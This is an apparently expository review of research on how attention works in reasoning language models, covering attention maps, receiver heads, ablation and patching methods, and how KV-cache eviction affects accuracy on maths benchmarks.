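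This is less surprising given how attention is computed. In the earlier three-token example, the last two tokens had the same value vector, so moving all the weight from one to the other changes the attention map but not the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each input and left the rest of the network alone. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that weights made this way don't belong to any model that training would produce, so they trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention. They partly succeeded, but the weights from ordinary training were more useful when built into a simpler network. On some of the tasks, equal weights for every word did just as well as learned ones, so those tasks couldn't show much about attention either way. They also pointed out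 that several explanations can be valid at once, so finding an alternative set of weights is a problem only for someone who claims that the original set is the only possible explanation.

I think the reply refutes the blanket claim in the first paper's title, but it doesn't show that we can rely on maps of attention weights in a modern language model.

Both papers studied a single layer of attention. A language model has dozens of layers, and after the first layer, each stored vector already contains information from other tokens.

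The same attention map can also support opposite interpretations. In *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) sorted heads in the last layer of Qwen3-8B by their attention patterns on a logic puzzle. They used the term "anchor heads" for those in which tokens mostly attended to themselves, and took their job to be retaining information. Elhage and colleagues had noticed heads in other models that also attend mainly to the current token, but the weights of those heads suggested that they may delete information. Distinguishing retention from deletion requires looking at what the head adds to the running vector.

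### Attention sinks

A head's weights always add up to one, even when nothing in the text matches its query. In that case the weight often lands on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

A sink can take most of a head's attention and still contribute very little to its output. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, while another token has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the other a vector of length 0.5, more than five times as long. Elhage and colleagues describe sink tokens as a resting position for the head. Scaling the weights by the length of the value vectors, as in the Dallas example, corrects for this. But even the scaled map only shows how much a head moves from each token, and later layers may leave that information unused or cancel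 it out.

A large weight on a sink can still be informative. When the models in the needle test made up an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the start of the input, which suggests the heads had failed to find the needle.

### What heads do on ordinary text

Researchers usually identify a type of head with a narrow test, such as repeated random tokens or a hidden sentence. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues at Anthropic released HeadVis, a tool that shows where a head attends across a broad sample of text. They found that a head's attention across such a sample rarely matches what a narrow test suggests. In June, Lin and Chanin announced a public version that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, 2026).

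One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was already known to help measure line length by attending from one line break to an earlier one. In HeadVis, it turned out to have two other, unrelated behaviours. It links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Luger and colleagues then tried other years and found that it attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit they hadn't seen in the examples.

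Another head was known for picking the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it has a single, broader job of finding relevant earlier content that the model is about to repeat, though they aren't fully convinced.

A third head shows that the word a lookup lands on can be a misleading guide to what the head is looking up. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, this head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. Luger and colleagues broke the attention score down into contributions from features, which are patterns in the network's vectors that correspond to recognisable concepts. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The largest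 contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key.

The vector of "a" contained the Zambian feature because an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and added the information to that vector. The later head seems to respond to places that don't belong together. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they used each of the other 51 African countries instead, the median weight was 0.27. A weight map would suggest that the model had returned to an indefinite article, although some of the information it fetched was about Zambia.

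These findings make the retrieval-head results harder to interpret. The heads that Wu and colleagues switched off may have other functions in ordinary text, and losing those functions could explain some of the damage to chain of thought. Luger and colleagues also note that heads that often attend over long distances matter most for long reasoning, but researchers have studied them less than other heads.

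### Attention and importance in long reasoning

Kolawole and Smith (2026), in *EPIKV*, tested whether the parts of a reasoning trace that receive the most attention are also the most important. They used two small open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In traces that led to correct answers, they replaced 32 tokens at a time with filler and had the model answer again. They labelled a stretch as important if replacing it changed the answer.

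This measure was more closely related to how sharply the network's running vector changed when the model produced a token than to the total attention the token had received. Kolawole and Smith call tokens with large changes "epiphany tokens". These tokens often mark a completed step or an intermediate result.

Attention was more useful when measured only from the most recent tokens. EpiKV saves memory by deleting entries from the cache during reasoning, and it decides what to keep largely by how much the last eight tokens attend to each entry. H2O instead keeps the tokens with the highest total attention, and RaaS keeps those that the model attended to most recently. With space for 512 tokens, the Llama model solved 56.6% of 495 competition maths problems under H2O, 64.8% under RaaS and 66.5% under EpiKV, compared with 69.9% when nothing was deleted. The order was the same for the Qwen model.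 The methods differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that attention weights are a better guide to what a model is using now than to what mattered over the whole trace.

The importance labels can miss text that the model relied on. They show whether the model can still reach its answer without a stretch of text, but the model may be able to reconstruct a missing step. If a trace states the same result twice, overwriting either copy could leave the answer unchanged, and both would then be labeled unimportant.

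### Ablation, masking and patching

To find out whether a head or a piece of text affects the output, researchers have to change something in the network and see what happens. Kadem and Zheng (2026) report in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that the field has moved from visualising attention to intervening on it. Three methods are common.

Ablation switches off a component, for example by setting a head's output to zero or to its average. Unlike a map of attention weights, it gives evidence that the model needs the head for a task. It doesn't show which text the head was using, and if the head has several functions, ablation removes all of them.

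Ablation can also make a head look less important than it is, because other heads may take over. Wang, Variengien and colleagues described an example in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), using GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers switched off the heads that normally copy the name, backup heads did much of the copying instead. The weaker retrieval heads that recovered part of the needle are a similar case.

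Switching off a head can also overstate its importance. Later layers have learned to work with the head's normal output, and setting it to zero may put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Accuracy could then drop because of the disruption rather than the loss of the head's information. Switching off random heads for comparison helps, but many of them may contribute little to begin with. A stricter comparison would use heads whose outputs are as large as those of the heads being tested.

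Attention masking leaves the heads on but blocks their access to chosen tokens, usually in the same way the causal mask blocks later tokens. This shows which text matters, at least for the tokens and layers where the block applies. But the remaining weights must still add up to one. In the three-token example, blocking the first token raises the weights of the other two from 0.11 to 0.5 each. The head then receives nothing from the first token and much more from the other two, and either change could affect the answer.

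Masking can also miss text that the model used, if the information has already moved to another token's column. In the Dallas example, the information needed to answer had reached the last column by layer 25. Blocking attention to "Dallas" only from that layer on would probably leave the answer unchanged, even though the answer depended on the word. Even blocking it from the first layer leaves whatever other tokens have copied from "Dallas", unless those tokens are blocked as well.

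Activation patching runs the network on two prompts and copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, as in the Oakland experiment described earlier. Repeating this layer by layer shows where information is and when it moves. If the answer changes to the one that fits the prompt the state was copied from, that is better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because random damage would rarely produce that particular answer.

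The copied vector comes from a real run, so it is usually less unnatural than a zero, but the network may still never produce that combination of activations by itself. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. The Dallas and Oakland prompts both ask for a state capital, so swapping vectors between them can't reveal where the network represents the request for a capital. If the network stores the same information in several places, replacing one copy may not change the output.

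The method works best when the two prompts match token for token. That is easy to arrange for a short question about a city, but two reasoning traces usually diverge after a few words, and then a position in one has no obvious counterpart in the other.

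## Which earlier steps does a reasoning model return to?

Two reasoning traces rarely line up well enough for patching, but researchers can stop a single trace at any sentence and generate many continuations from there. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors* with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model that learned to reason from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They also measured which earlier sentences the model attended to, and what changed when it couldn't attend to them.

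They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 maths problems and chose ten that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each of these, they kept one trace with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories. Calculations made up 33% of the sentences, recalled facts and problem details 20%, plans 16% and expressions of doubt 14%. The doubt category includes backtracking, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier." The remaining sentences rephrased the problem, summarised results, checked earlier steps or stated the final answer.

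### Replacing a sentence

An easy way to look for important sentences is to interrupt the model after each one, make it answer and see where the answers change. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this, calculations changed the answers most. But a plan can look unimportant on this test even if it leads to the right answer, because the model hasn't carried it out yet when it has to answer.

Their main measure therefore lets the model finish. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They left out new sentences that were close in meaning to the original, and then compared the final answers:

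$$\text{importance}=\sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

Here p_with(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when the original sentence stays, and p_without(a) is the share when a different sentence replaces it. The importance is zero if the sentence doesn't affect the answers. Suppose that when the sentence is replaced, the model answers "20" 60% of the time and "19" 40% of the time, but when it stays, those shares are 20% and 80%. The importance is then 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38.

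By this measure, plans and expressions of doubt mattered more than calculations and recalled facts. The same was true in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The preceding text largely determines many calculations. For example, once the model starts to multiply 6 by 256, nearly every continuation will contain 1,536. The estimates for such sentences are also less reliable, because few of the replacements differ enough in meaning to be included in the estimate.

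A high score doesn't show that the model re-reads the sentence later, because a plan might directly affect only the next few sentences, which then affect the rest.

### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues measured which sentences the model attends to from a distance. For each attention head, they averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences. They then scored each sentence by the attention it received from later sentences, leaving out its close neighbours.

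Some heads concentrated on a few sentences. Bogdan and colleagues call these receiver heads and identified them by computing the kurtosis of each head's scores, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. For ten sentences, it is about 8.1 if one has a score of 1 and the rest have 0, but only 1 if five have a score of 1 and five have 0.

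The same heads tended to stand out on different problems. A head's kurtosis on one half of the problems correlated with its kurtosis on the other half at 0.67. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60. But the correlation was 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of doubt, and checks, and very little to calculations. The Llama model showed the same ranking, but the differences were smaller. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) has since applied the method to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version.

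A model solving maths problems may often look up its earlier calculations even though they receive low scores. The score averages attention over all later sentences and leaves out the nearest ones, so a number that the model needs only once, two sentences after calculating it, will score close to zero. The high scores for plans, doubts and checks show that these sentences keep receiving attention over long stretches of the trace.

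A sentence's position also affects its score. A sentence late in a trace shares attention with more earlier text, which lowers its score, but the sentences that follow it are all fairly close, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these position effects invalidated their results, but they corrected for them only by leaving out close neighbours.

### How many bits does 66666 need?

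The third method masks attention to one sentence at a time, in every layer and head. Bogdan and colleagues keep the text the same and measure how much the model's probabilities for each later sentence change. This should isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

They applied all three methods to a trace about the base-16 number 66666. The problem asks how many binary digits, or bits, this number has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the first digit needs only three bits, and the correct answer is 19. The trace goes roughly as follows, with the sentences numbered from 0:

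| Sentences | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| 2–11 | Five digits with four bits each make 20 bits. |
| 12 | It should check this, in case a leading zero affects the count. |
| 13–33 | It converts the number to decimal and gets 419,430. |
| 34–41 | This is between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so it needs 19 bits. |
| 42–45 | This disagrees with the earlier answer of 20, so there must be a mistake. |
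| 46–63 | It repeats the conversion and gets 419,430 and 19 bits again. |
| 64–66 | It asks why the answers differ and suggests that leading zeros don't count. |

Resampling showed that the chance of a correct final answer had been falling since sentence 6 but rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal. Forcing the model to answer immediately would have missed this change, because the model had not yet done the conversion. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. The two that started to convert the number as a whole led to the right answer, and the other three led to wrong ones.

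Masking revealed links over much longer distances. Blocking attention to sentence 12 markedly affected sentence 43, where the model notes that the new result is 19 bits, and sentence 66, where it explains the difference. Bogdan and colleagues interpret these links as self-correction, in which an early proposal conflicts with a later result and the model then resolves the conflict. The link to sentence 66 may have a simpler explanation, which is that the model drew on sentence 12's mention of a leading zero.

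Blocking sentence 32, which contains the result 419,430, mainly affected sentence 46, where the model decides to check its calculations, and sentence 59, where it writes "That seems correct." The check repeats the earlier multiplications and additions with the same numbers in the same order, but it writes 6 × 65536 without working out 65,536 again. The experiment doesn't show whether the model recalculated the rest or copied the earlier lines, much as an induction head continues a repeated pattern. If it copied them, the check could not have caught a mistake.

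### How well the measures agree

Across all 20 traces, the three methods agreed weakly. A sentence's receiver-head score had a rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences as measured by resampling, and 0.19 with the effect as measured by masking. Resampling and masking correlated with each other at 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Almost all traces showed a positive correlation, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance. But a rank correlation of 0.2 means one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other.

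Bogdan and colleagues point out that the methods measure partly different things and that resampling is noisy, both of which would lower the correlations. Masking also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Whatever the reason, a high receiver-head score is poor evidence that any particular sentence mattered.

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested the masking method in another way. They used language models to divide reasoning traces into steps and link each step to the earlier steps that it builds on, checks or restates. Steps averaged between 1.3 and 2.0 links back, so most seem to build directly on very little earlier text. They then tested whether masking could predict these links, using competition maths problems and the open model QwQ-32B. Masking did better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the ones nearest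 to it.

This could mean that masking mostly reflects distance, or that the model depends on text that a reader wouldn't consider a premise. The links were also imperfect, since the model that produced them reached an F1 score of 0.65 against human annotations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Do receiver heads matter for accuracy?

Bogdan and colleagues also switched off receiver heads on 32 problems and ran the model 16 times on each. For comparison, they switched off the same number of other heads in the same layers.

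| Heads switched off, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Switching off 128 heads, about 7% of the total, did not significantly change accuracy, whether or not they were receiver heads. The difference between receiver heads and other heads was clear only with 512 switched off, more than a quarter of the total (p = 0.02). Switching off 512 other heads lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points, and switching off 512 receiver heads lowered it by about 10 points more.

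By contrast, a Llama 2 model failed most needle tests when retrieval heads making up only about 5% of its heads were turned off. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, and Bogdan and colleagues suggest that a long trace gives the model many chances to recover from errors. But a head also has to copy text to count as a retrieval head, whereas it only has to concentrate its attention to count as a receiver head. Since a large attention weight is weak evidence that the model uses the text it attends to, some receiver heads may contribute little to the reasoning.

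It is also unclear whether training a model to reason produces receiver heads. When Bogdan and colleagues ran the same traces through the Qwen model without reasoning training, its receiver heads were less focused. The most-attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model. But the two Llama models showed no such difference, and Bogdan and colleagues call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous".

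### Tokens that lose attention and regain it

In *LazyEviction*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied individual tokens in two small DeepSeek-R1 distillations, Llama-8B and Qwen-7B. They wanted to save memory by deleting cache entries, so they needed to know whether a token the model seems to have finished with may become useful again. They report that over 90% of tokens lose attention and later regain it.

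In this analysis, a token counts as active at a step if it receives an attention weight above 0.0001. Its maximum recurrence interval is the longest gap between two consecutive active steps. For example, a token that is active at steps 100, 101 and 140 has a maximum interval of 39. Any token with a maximum interval above 1 counts as recurring.

This definition is easy to meet. A token that is active at step 100, falls just below the threshold at step 101 and is active again at step 102 has an interval of 2, so it counts. The threshold is also low. A head that spread its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens would give each one 0.001, ten times the threshold, and over 8,000 tokens each would still get 0.000125. The 90% figure therefore mostly shows that attention fluctuates from one step to the next.

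The lengths of the gaps are more informative. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the Qwen model's traces could reach 8,000 tokens, but for 80% of tokens the longest gap was under 175 steps, or about six sentences at the average sentence length in the *Thought Anchors* traces. The other 20% went at least that long without attention above the threshold and then regained it. These tokens are better candidates for selective return, although a weight barely above the threshold wouldn't show that the model used them. In the one trace that Zhang and colleagues annotate, the recurring tokens include intermediate results and the conditions stated in the problem.

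*RaaS* (2025), another method for saving memory, describes two patterns, which it calls milestone tokens and phoenix tokens. Milestone tokens receive a lot of attention for a while, then fade and never receive much again. They resemble lemmas in a mathematical proof, which later steps can use without going back to the lemmas' own proofs. Phoenix tokens receive little attention for long enough that a memory-saving method would delete them, and then become important again.

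The apparent conflict between these patterns and the claim that over 90% of tokens recur could come from the studies using different thresholds. A milestone token whose weight fades from 0.05 and then fluctuates around 0.0001 never regains high attention, but it would count as recurring under the looser definition.

### Attention to the question as the trace grows

If models mostly build on recent steps and a few earlier ones, the original question might gradually have less influence on their reasoning. Several studies find that the prompt's share of attention falls during long reasoning. Part of this is arithmetic, because a head's attention weights always add up to one and the reasoning keeps adding tokens. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) calls this attention dilution.

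Suppose a question has 100 tokens with an attention score of 1 each, and every reasoning token has a score of 0. After softmax, the question gets about 73% of the attention when the model has written 100 reasoning tokens, 21% after 1,000 and 2.6% after 10,000. The share falls because there are more reasoning tokens, but each question token still gets about 2.7 times as much attention as each reasoning token. A falling share therefore doesn't by itself show that the model gives question tokens less weight relative to reasoning tokens.

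*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) tracked attention during generation on four benchmarks. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then steadily declined, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. Dilution could explain much of the decline in attention to the image, but it can't explain the initial rise.

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that a reasoning model gave less attention to the image in its prompt than a non-reasoning model did, especially in deeper layers, and more to the text instructions. Reasoning models also more often described things that weren't in the image. Reduced attention to the image is a plausible cause, but the comparison doesn't establish it.

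Reasoning can also interfere with following instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues (*When Thinking Fails*, 2025) tested models on prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy in 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Models often focused on the content and neglected a simple limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule.

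Li and colleagues then measured how much attention the model gave to the words stating each requirement while it wrote its answer. Attention was lower when the model had reasoned first, which they suggest may partly explain the mistakes. Dilution would produce a similar drop, though, because the answer comes after a long stretch of reasoning. The reasoning may also have restated the requirement. The answer could then draw on the newer copy, and attention to the original wording would underestimate how much the model used the requirement.

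In *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of distance and dilution by measuring attention scores before the softmax. They had Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B solve 60 competition maths problems, and used a larger model to mark the most important conclusions in each trace. They then inserted blank filler between these conclusions and the answer. Increasing the distance by 40% lowered the score from the answer to the conclusions by 19.2% in Qwen's last layer and by 3.3% in Gemma's last layer with full-range attention.

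A score that is 19.2% lower doesn't mean 19.2% less attention, because softmax would produce the same weights if every token's score fell by the same amount. The scores are also averages over all heads in a layer, which could hide a few heads that still give the conclusions high scores.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studies a task in which a model counts certain items scattered through a long text, listing them in its reasoning. Just before the model writes each item, some heads attend to that item in the prompt. This resembles the iteration heads in toy models, which fetch the next digit at each step. Attention averages can miss this pattern, since a model can evidently return to specific items in its input even as the input's total share of attention falls.

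Correct and incorrect reasoning traces may also differ in how closely they are connected to the question. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) compares the two for the same prompts. In the early layers, correct traces remained visibly connected to the question and to several earlier steps, while incorrect ones depended mostly on what the model had just written. Losing the connection to the question might cause errors, or the model might rely less on the question after it has made an error.

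Attending less to the input may do little harm if the model has already written down what it needs. *Do VLMs Need to Keep Looking at Long Videos?* (2026) reports that going back to the video adds little once the relevant evidence is in the text.

### "Let me re-read the question"

Reasoning models sometimes write that they will re-read the question. They might then attend more to the question, write parts of it out again, or carry on as before. Nobody appears to have measured how often each of these happens.

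The phrase enters the cache, and later queries can depend on it, so it could lead some heads to attend to the question. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, and the phrase can't change the question's stored vectors.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on attention in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, a study of five open reasoning models. They distinguish direct answers from traces with useful reflection, in which the model revises or verifies earlier steps before settling on an answer. They conclude that reflection shifts attention towards the prompt.

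This result doesn't show that attention shifts when the model writes a reflective sentence, because it comes from comparing whole traces on different sets of questions. The measure is also confusing. The paper describes it as the share of attention that goes to the prompt, but the formula adds up attention to the generated text. The conclusion about useful reflection fits the formula, but elsewhere the paper treats high values as a sign of attention to the prompt.

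Restating is easier to observe. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes one trace from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a problem that uses an unfamiliar operator. Early on, the model paraphrases the operator, immediately checks the paraphrase against the problem statement and corrects a misreading. Much later, it writes "Wait, but the problem says" and quotes from the problem again, but this time it rechecks a step it had already confirmed and generates about 700 more tokens without making progress.

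Quoting the question gives the model a second copy with new vectors, which merely announcing a return to the question doesn't. An experiment by Lei and colleagues gives some indication of how a late copy affects the answer. They added a list of the main conclusions to complete reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B and measured the probability of the correct answer, which was 0.545 without a copy of the question and 0.557 with one. When they used the list without the reasoning trace, adding the question lowered the probability from 0.387 to 0.273.

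More attention to the question also doesn't by itself show that the model has returned to it in a useful way. When Xu and colleagues gave Llama 2 the question twice, the share of attention on question tokens during the answer rose from 0.32 to 0.40. But repeating the question roughly doubled the number of question tokens, so their share could have risen even if the model didn't focus more closely on the question.

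A direct test would compare continuations from the same point in a trace, some starting with "let me re-read the question" and others with a neutral phrase of the same length. Researchers could count how often the model restates the question and measure how much information attention heads move from the original question into the continuation. They could then mask the original question immediately after each phrase. If the announcement makes the model return to the question, masking should change the continuation more after the announcement than after the neutral phrase.

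## What happens when earlier text is put out of the model's reach?

When researchers mask a sentence and keep the rest of a trace fixed, they can measure how the model's probabilities change, but the model can't write anything different to make up for the loss. With eviction it can, because the software permanently deletes entries from the KV cache while the model is still writing, and the model continues with what is left. If it still reaches the right answer, it either didn't need the deleted entries or got the information some other way.

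Engineers developed eviction to save memory, and most of the studies test which entries a service can safely delete. The results also show which earlier text a model needs to be able to look up.

As with masking, the model may already have copied information from the deleted text into the representations of other tokens, so eviction tests only whether the model still needs direct access to that text.

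### Losing the question

*Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested eviction on four open reasoning models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning. The tests used six sets of maths, science and programming problems.

In this setup, each head can keep a fixed number of cache entries plus the 64 newest. After every 64 new tokens, the software deletes entries until the head is back at its limit. On MATH500 the limit was 1,024 entries. Qwen3-4B wrote about 5,300 tokens per problem when nothing was deleted, so this limit left it without access to most of its own reasoning.

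Wang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing what to keep:

- The random rule draws entries by lot, separately for each head.
- The recent-text rule keeps only the newest entries.
- SnapKV keeps the entries that the last few queries attended to most.
- R-KV works like SnapKV but marks down entries whose keys resemble many others.
- VaSE mainly favours entries whose value vectors contain a wide range of numbers.

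They ran each rule with and without exempting the whole prompt from deletion. They call the random rule with this exemption "Random Attention." The table shows accuracy on MATH500.

| Rule | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, prompt kept | Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning, prompt kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 93.9% | – | 92.2% | – |
| Random | 45.9% | 87.4% | 75.9% | 91.0% |
| Recent text | 24.6% | 84.3% | 66.5% | 88.4% |
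| SnapKV | 70.3% | 82.9% | 84.4% | 88.9% |
| VaSE | 80.9% | 81.2% | 85.3% | 89.5% |
| R-KV | 81.0% | 81.2% | 90.9% | 90.2% |

Keeping the prompt nearly doubled Qwen3-4B's accuracy under the random rule and more than tripled it under the recent-text rule. LiveCodeBench prompts average 557 tokens, six times as many as MATH500 prompts, so a MATH500 prompt averages about 93 tokens and takes up less than a tenth of the space.

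The random rule deletes an unprotected prompt fairly quickly. An entry survives each round of deletion with a probability of 1,024/1,088, or about 0.94. After 11 rounds, or about 700 tokens, a head has lost roughly half of the prompt. After about 4,000 tokens, it has about 2% left. Phi-4-reasoning wrote only 2,700 tokens per problem with a full cache, which may be why it lost less accuracy than Qwen3-4B.

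The other rules fit the same pattern. Wang and colleagues found that SnapKV kept the least of the prompt, with a typical head holding only 11% to 22% of it. Of the three scoring methods, SnapKV gained the most when the prompt was exempt. R-KV, which had kept the most, never gained more than 1.9 points in the four main comparisons.

Under the recent-text rule, Qwen3-4B scored 9.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model must often have failed to produce a valid answer, which looks worse than forgetting a detail. The prompt also contains the instructions and the markers that set up the conversation, and losing those could do as much harm as losing the question.

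### Did the model just lose its attention sinks?

The first tokens of a prompt often act as attention sinks. If deleting them disrupts the heads that rely on them, part of the drop in accuracy would come from that disruption rather than from losing the question.

The random and recent-text rules did not protect the sinks. Wang and colleagues say that the recent-text rule kept none of the prompt and that the random rule kept prompt tokens at the same rate as other tokens. The fall from 93.9% to 45.9% may therefore overstate how much the model relies on the question itself.

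SnapKV allows a cleaner comparison because it kept the attention sinks with or without the prompt exemption. Also keeping the rest of the prompt still raised accuracy by 12.6 points for Qwen3-4B on MATH500 and 22.5 points for Phi-4-reasoning on GPQA-Diamond.

*Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) also found that keeping only the first few tokens and a window of recent text was not enough to match the full cache. It tested StreamingLLM, which works this way, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH500. The model scored 3% when the cache held 128 entries and 29% when it held 512, compared with 46% with the full cache. These caches were much smaller than the ones Wang and colleagues used, though, so the low scores partly reflect the lack of space.

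Nobody seems to have tested the random rule with only the sinks exempt, which would show how much of its drop comes from each cause. The SnapKV result already shows that the rest of the prompt matters too.

### Why losing the reasoning does less damage

When the prompt was kept, deleting random parts of the reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 6.5 points on MATH500, about 3 points on both GPQA-Diamond and the AIME maths competitions, and 2.4 points on another maths competition, HMMT. TriAttention, which also keeps the prompt but selects entries by predicting how much attention each will receive, did no better on average. Across 20 comparisons with random deletion, its results ranged from 2.8 points better to 2.9 points worse, and the average difference was zero.

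Wang and colleagues attribute this to how often each kind of text appears. The user states the question only once, and the model cannot recover it after deletion. But the model keeps restating the results it is still using as it reasons, so random deletion is likely to leave at least one copy.

This account is plausible, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the restating and did not measure it. They rely on earlier work on R-KV that documents repetition in reasoning traces. To test the idea directly, researchers would have to check whether the model fails more often when the last surviving statement of a result disappears.

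The same numbers could also mean that the model has finished with most of its old reasoning. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example ((42 + 84) × 4) − 5. After adding 42 and 84, the model needs the result, 126, but not the steps that produced it. The recent-text rule fits this explanation well. Qwen3-4B scored 84.3% when it could look up only the prompt and about the last 1,000 tokens. In the LazyEviction measurements of small reasoning models, most tokens that lost attention regained it well within that distance.

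Information from deleted text can also survive in the vectors of newer tokens. Suppose the window covers 2,048 tokens. When the oldest token still in the window was the newest, the model could use the 2,048 tokens before it to compute its vectors. Later tokens can pick up information about the deleted text from those vectors, and over many layers that information could in principle travel much further. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an estimate that the useful reach in practice is only about one and a half times the window.

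In one of their checks, a model generated up to 16,384 tokens with a window of 2,048. They then recomputed the probabilities of the last 2,048 tokens using different amounts of the text. When they used only those 2,048 tokens, the probabilities differed clearly from the original ones, even though each token could look back only 2,048 positions. Using the last 4,096 tokens removed much of the difference, and using the last 8,192 matched the original probabilities about as well as using the whole text. So text beyond the window does affect what the model writes, but most of that influence comes from text just outside it.

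The model also writes more when it loses earlier reasoning. Under the random rule with the prompt kept, Qwen3-4B's average output on MATH500 rose from 5,300 tokens to 7,100, and under unprotected SnapKV it rose to 14,200. The model may be working out again what it can no longer look up. The increase may also come from runs that never settled on an answer and continued to the limit of 32,768 tokens.

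### A fact that appears only once

If restating protects the reasoning, a fact that the model never restates should be much easier to lose. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a line such as "Let zq = 4729" into Qwen3-4B's real reasoning traces on MATH500 problems. They then added a question at the end that needed the value. The text was fixed in advance, so the model could not repeat the fact. The question came 1,536 tokens and 15 rounds of deletion after the fact.

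They then chose which heads kept the fact. Each layer of Qwen3-4B has eight key-value heads, and each stores its own keys and values, which several query heads share. The numbers below refer to these eight, so "one head" appears to mean the head with the same number in every layer.

| Heads that kept the fact | Trials in which the model gave the value |
|---|---|
| Best single head | 3% |
| Second-best single head | 1% |
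| These two together | 60% |
| Three heads | 83% |
| All eight | 99% |

Two heads that are nearly useless alone work well together. Part of the jump in successes occurs because the test requires the model to get all four digits right, so a partial improvement on each digit can turn almost no successes into many.

For this reason Wang and colleagues also used a graded measure, based on the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct value. It is 0 if the surviving copies are worth no more than having the fact deleted everywhere, and 1 if they are worth as much as having it everywhere:

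$$R=\frac{\sum_i\left(LP_i^{\text{test}}-LP_i^{\text{deleted}}\right)}{\sum_i\left(LP_i^{\text{kept}}-LP_i^{\text{deleted}}\right)}$$

LP is that log-probability, and i runs over the traces. LP averaged −0.19 with the fact kept everywhere and −13.59 with it deleted everywhere, so a condition that averaged −6.89 would have an R of 0.5. When an answer needed two planted values, keeping each in a different head gave an R of 0.31, compared with 0.10 and 0.16 for keeping only one of them. Heads evidently combine the information kept in them by this measure too.

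Another version of the test bears directly on whether lookup resembles reading. Wang and colleagues divided the fact's tokens among the heads so that no head held two neighbouring ones, which left no head with anything a person could read as a sentence. This made little difference, as the model recovered the value in 33% of trials, compared with 39% when the same amount of the fact survived as an intact sentence. R was almost identical, at 0.75 and 0.76.

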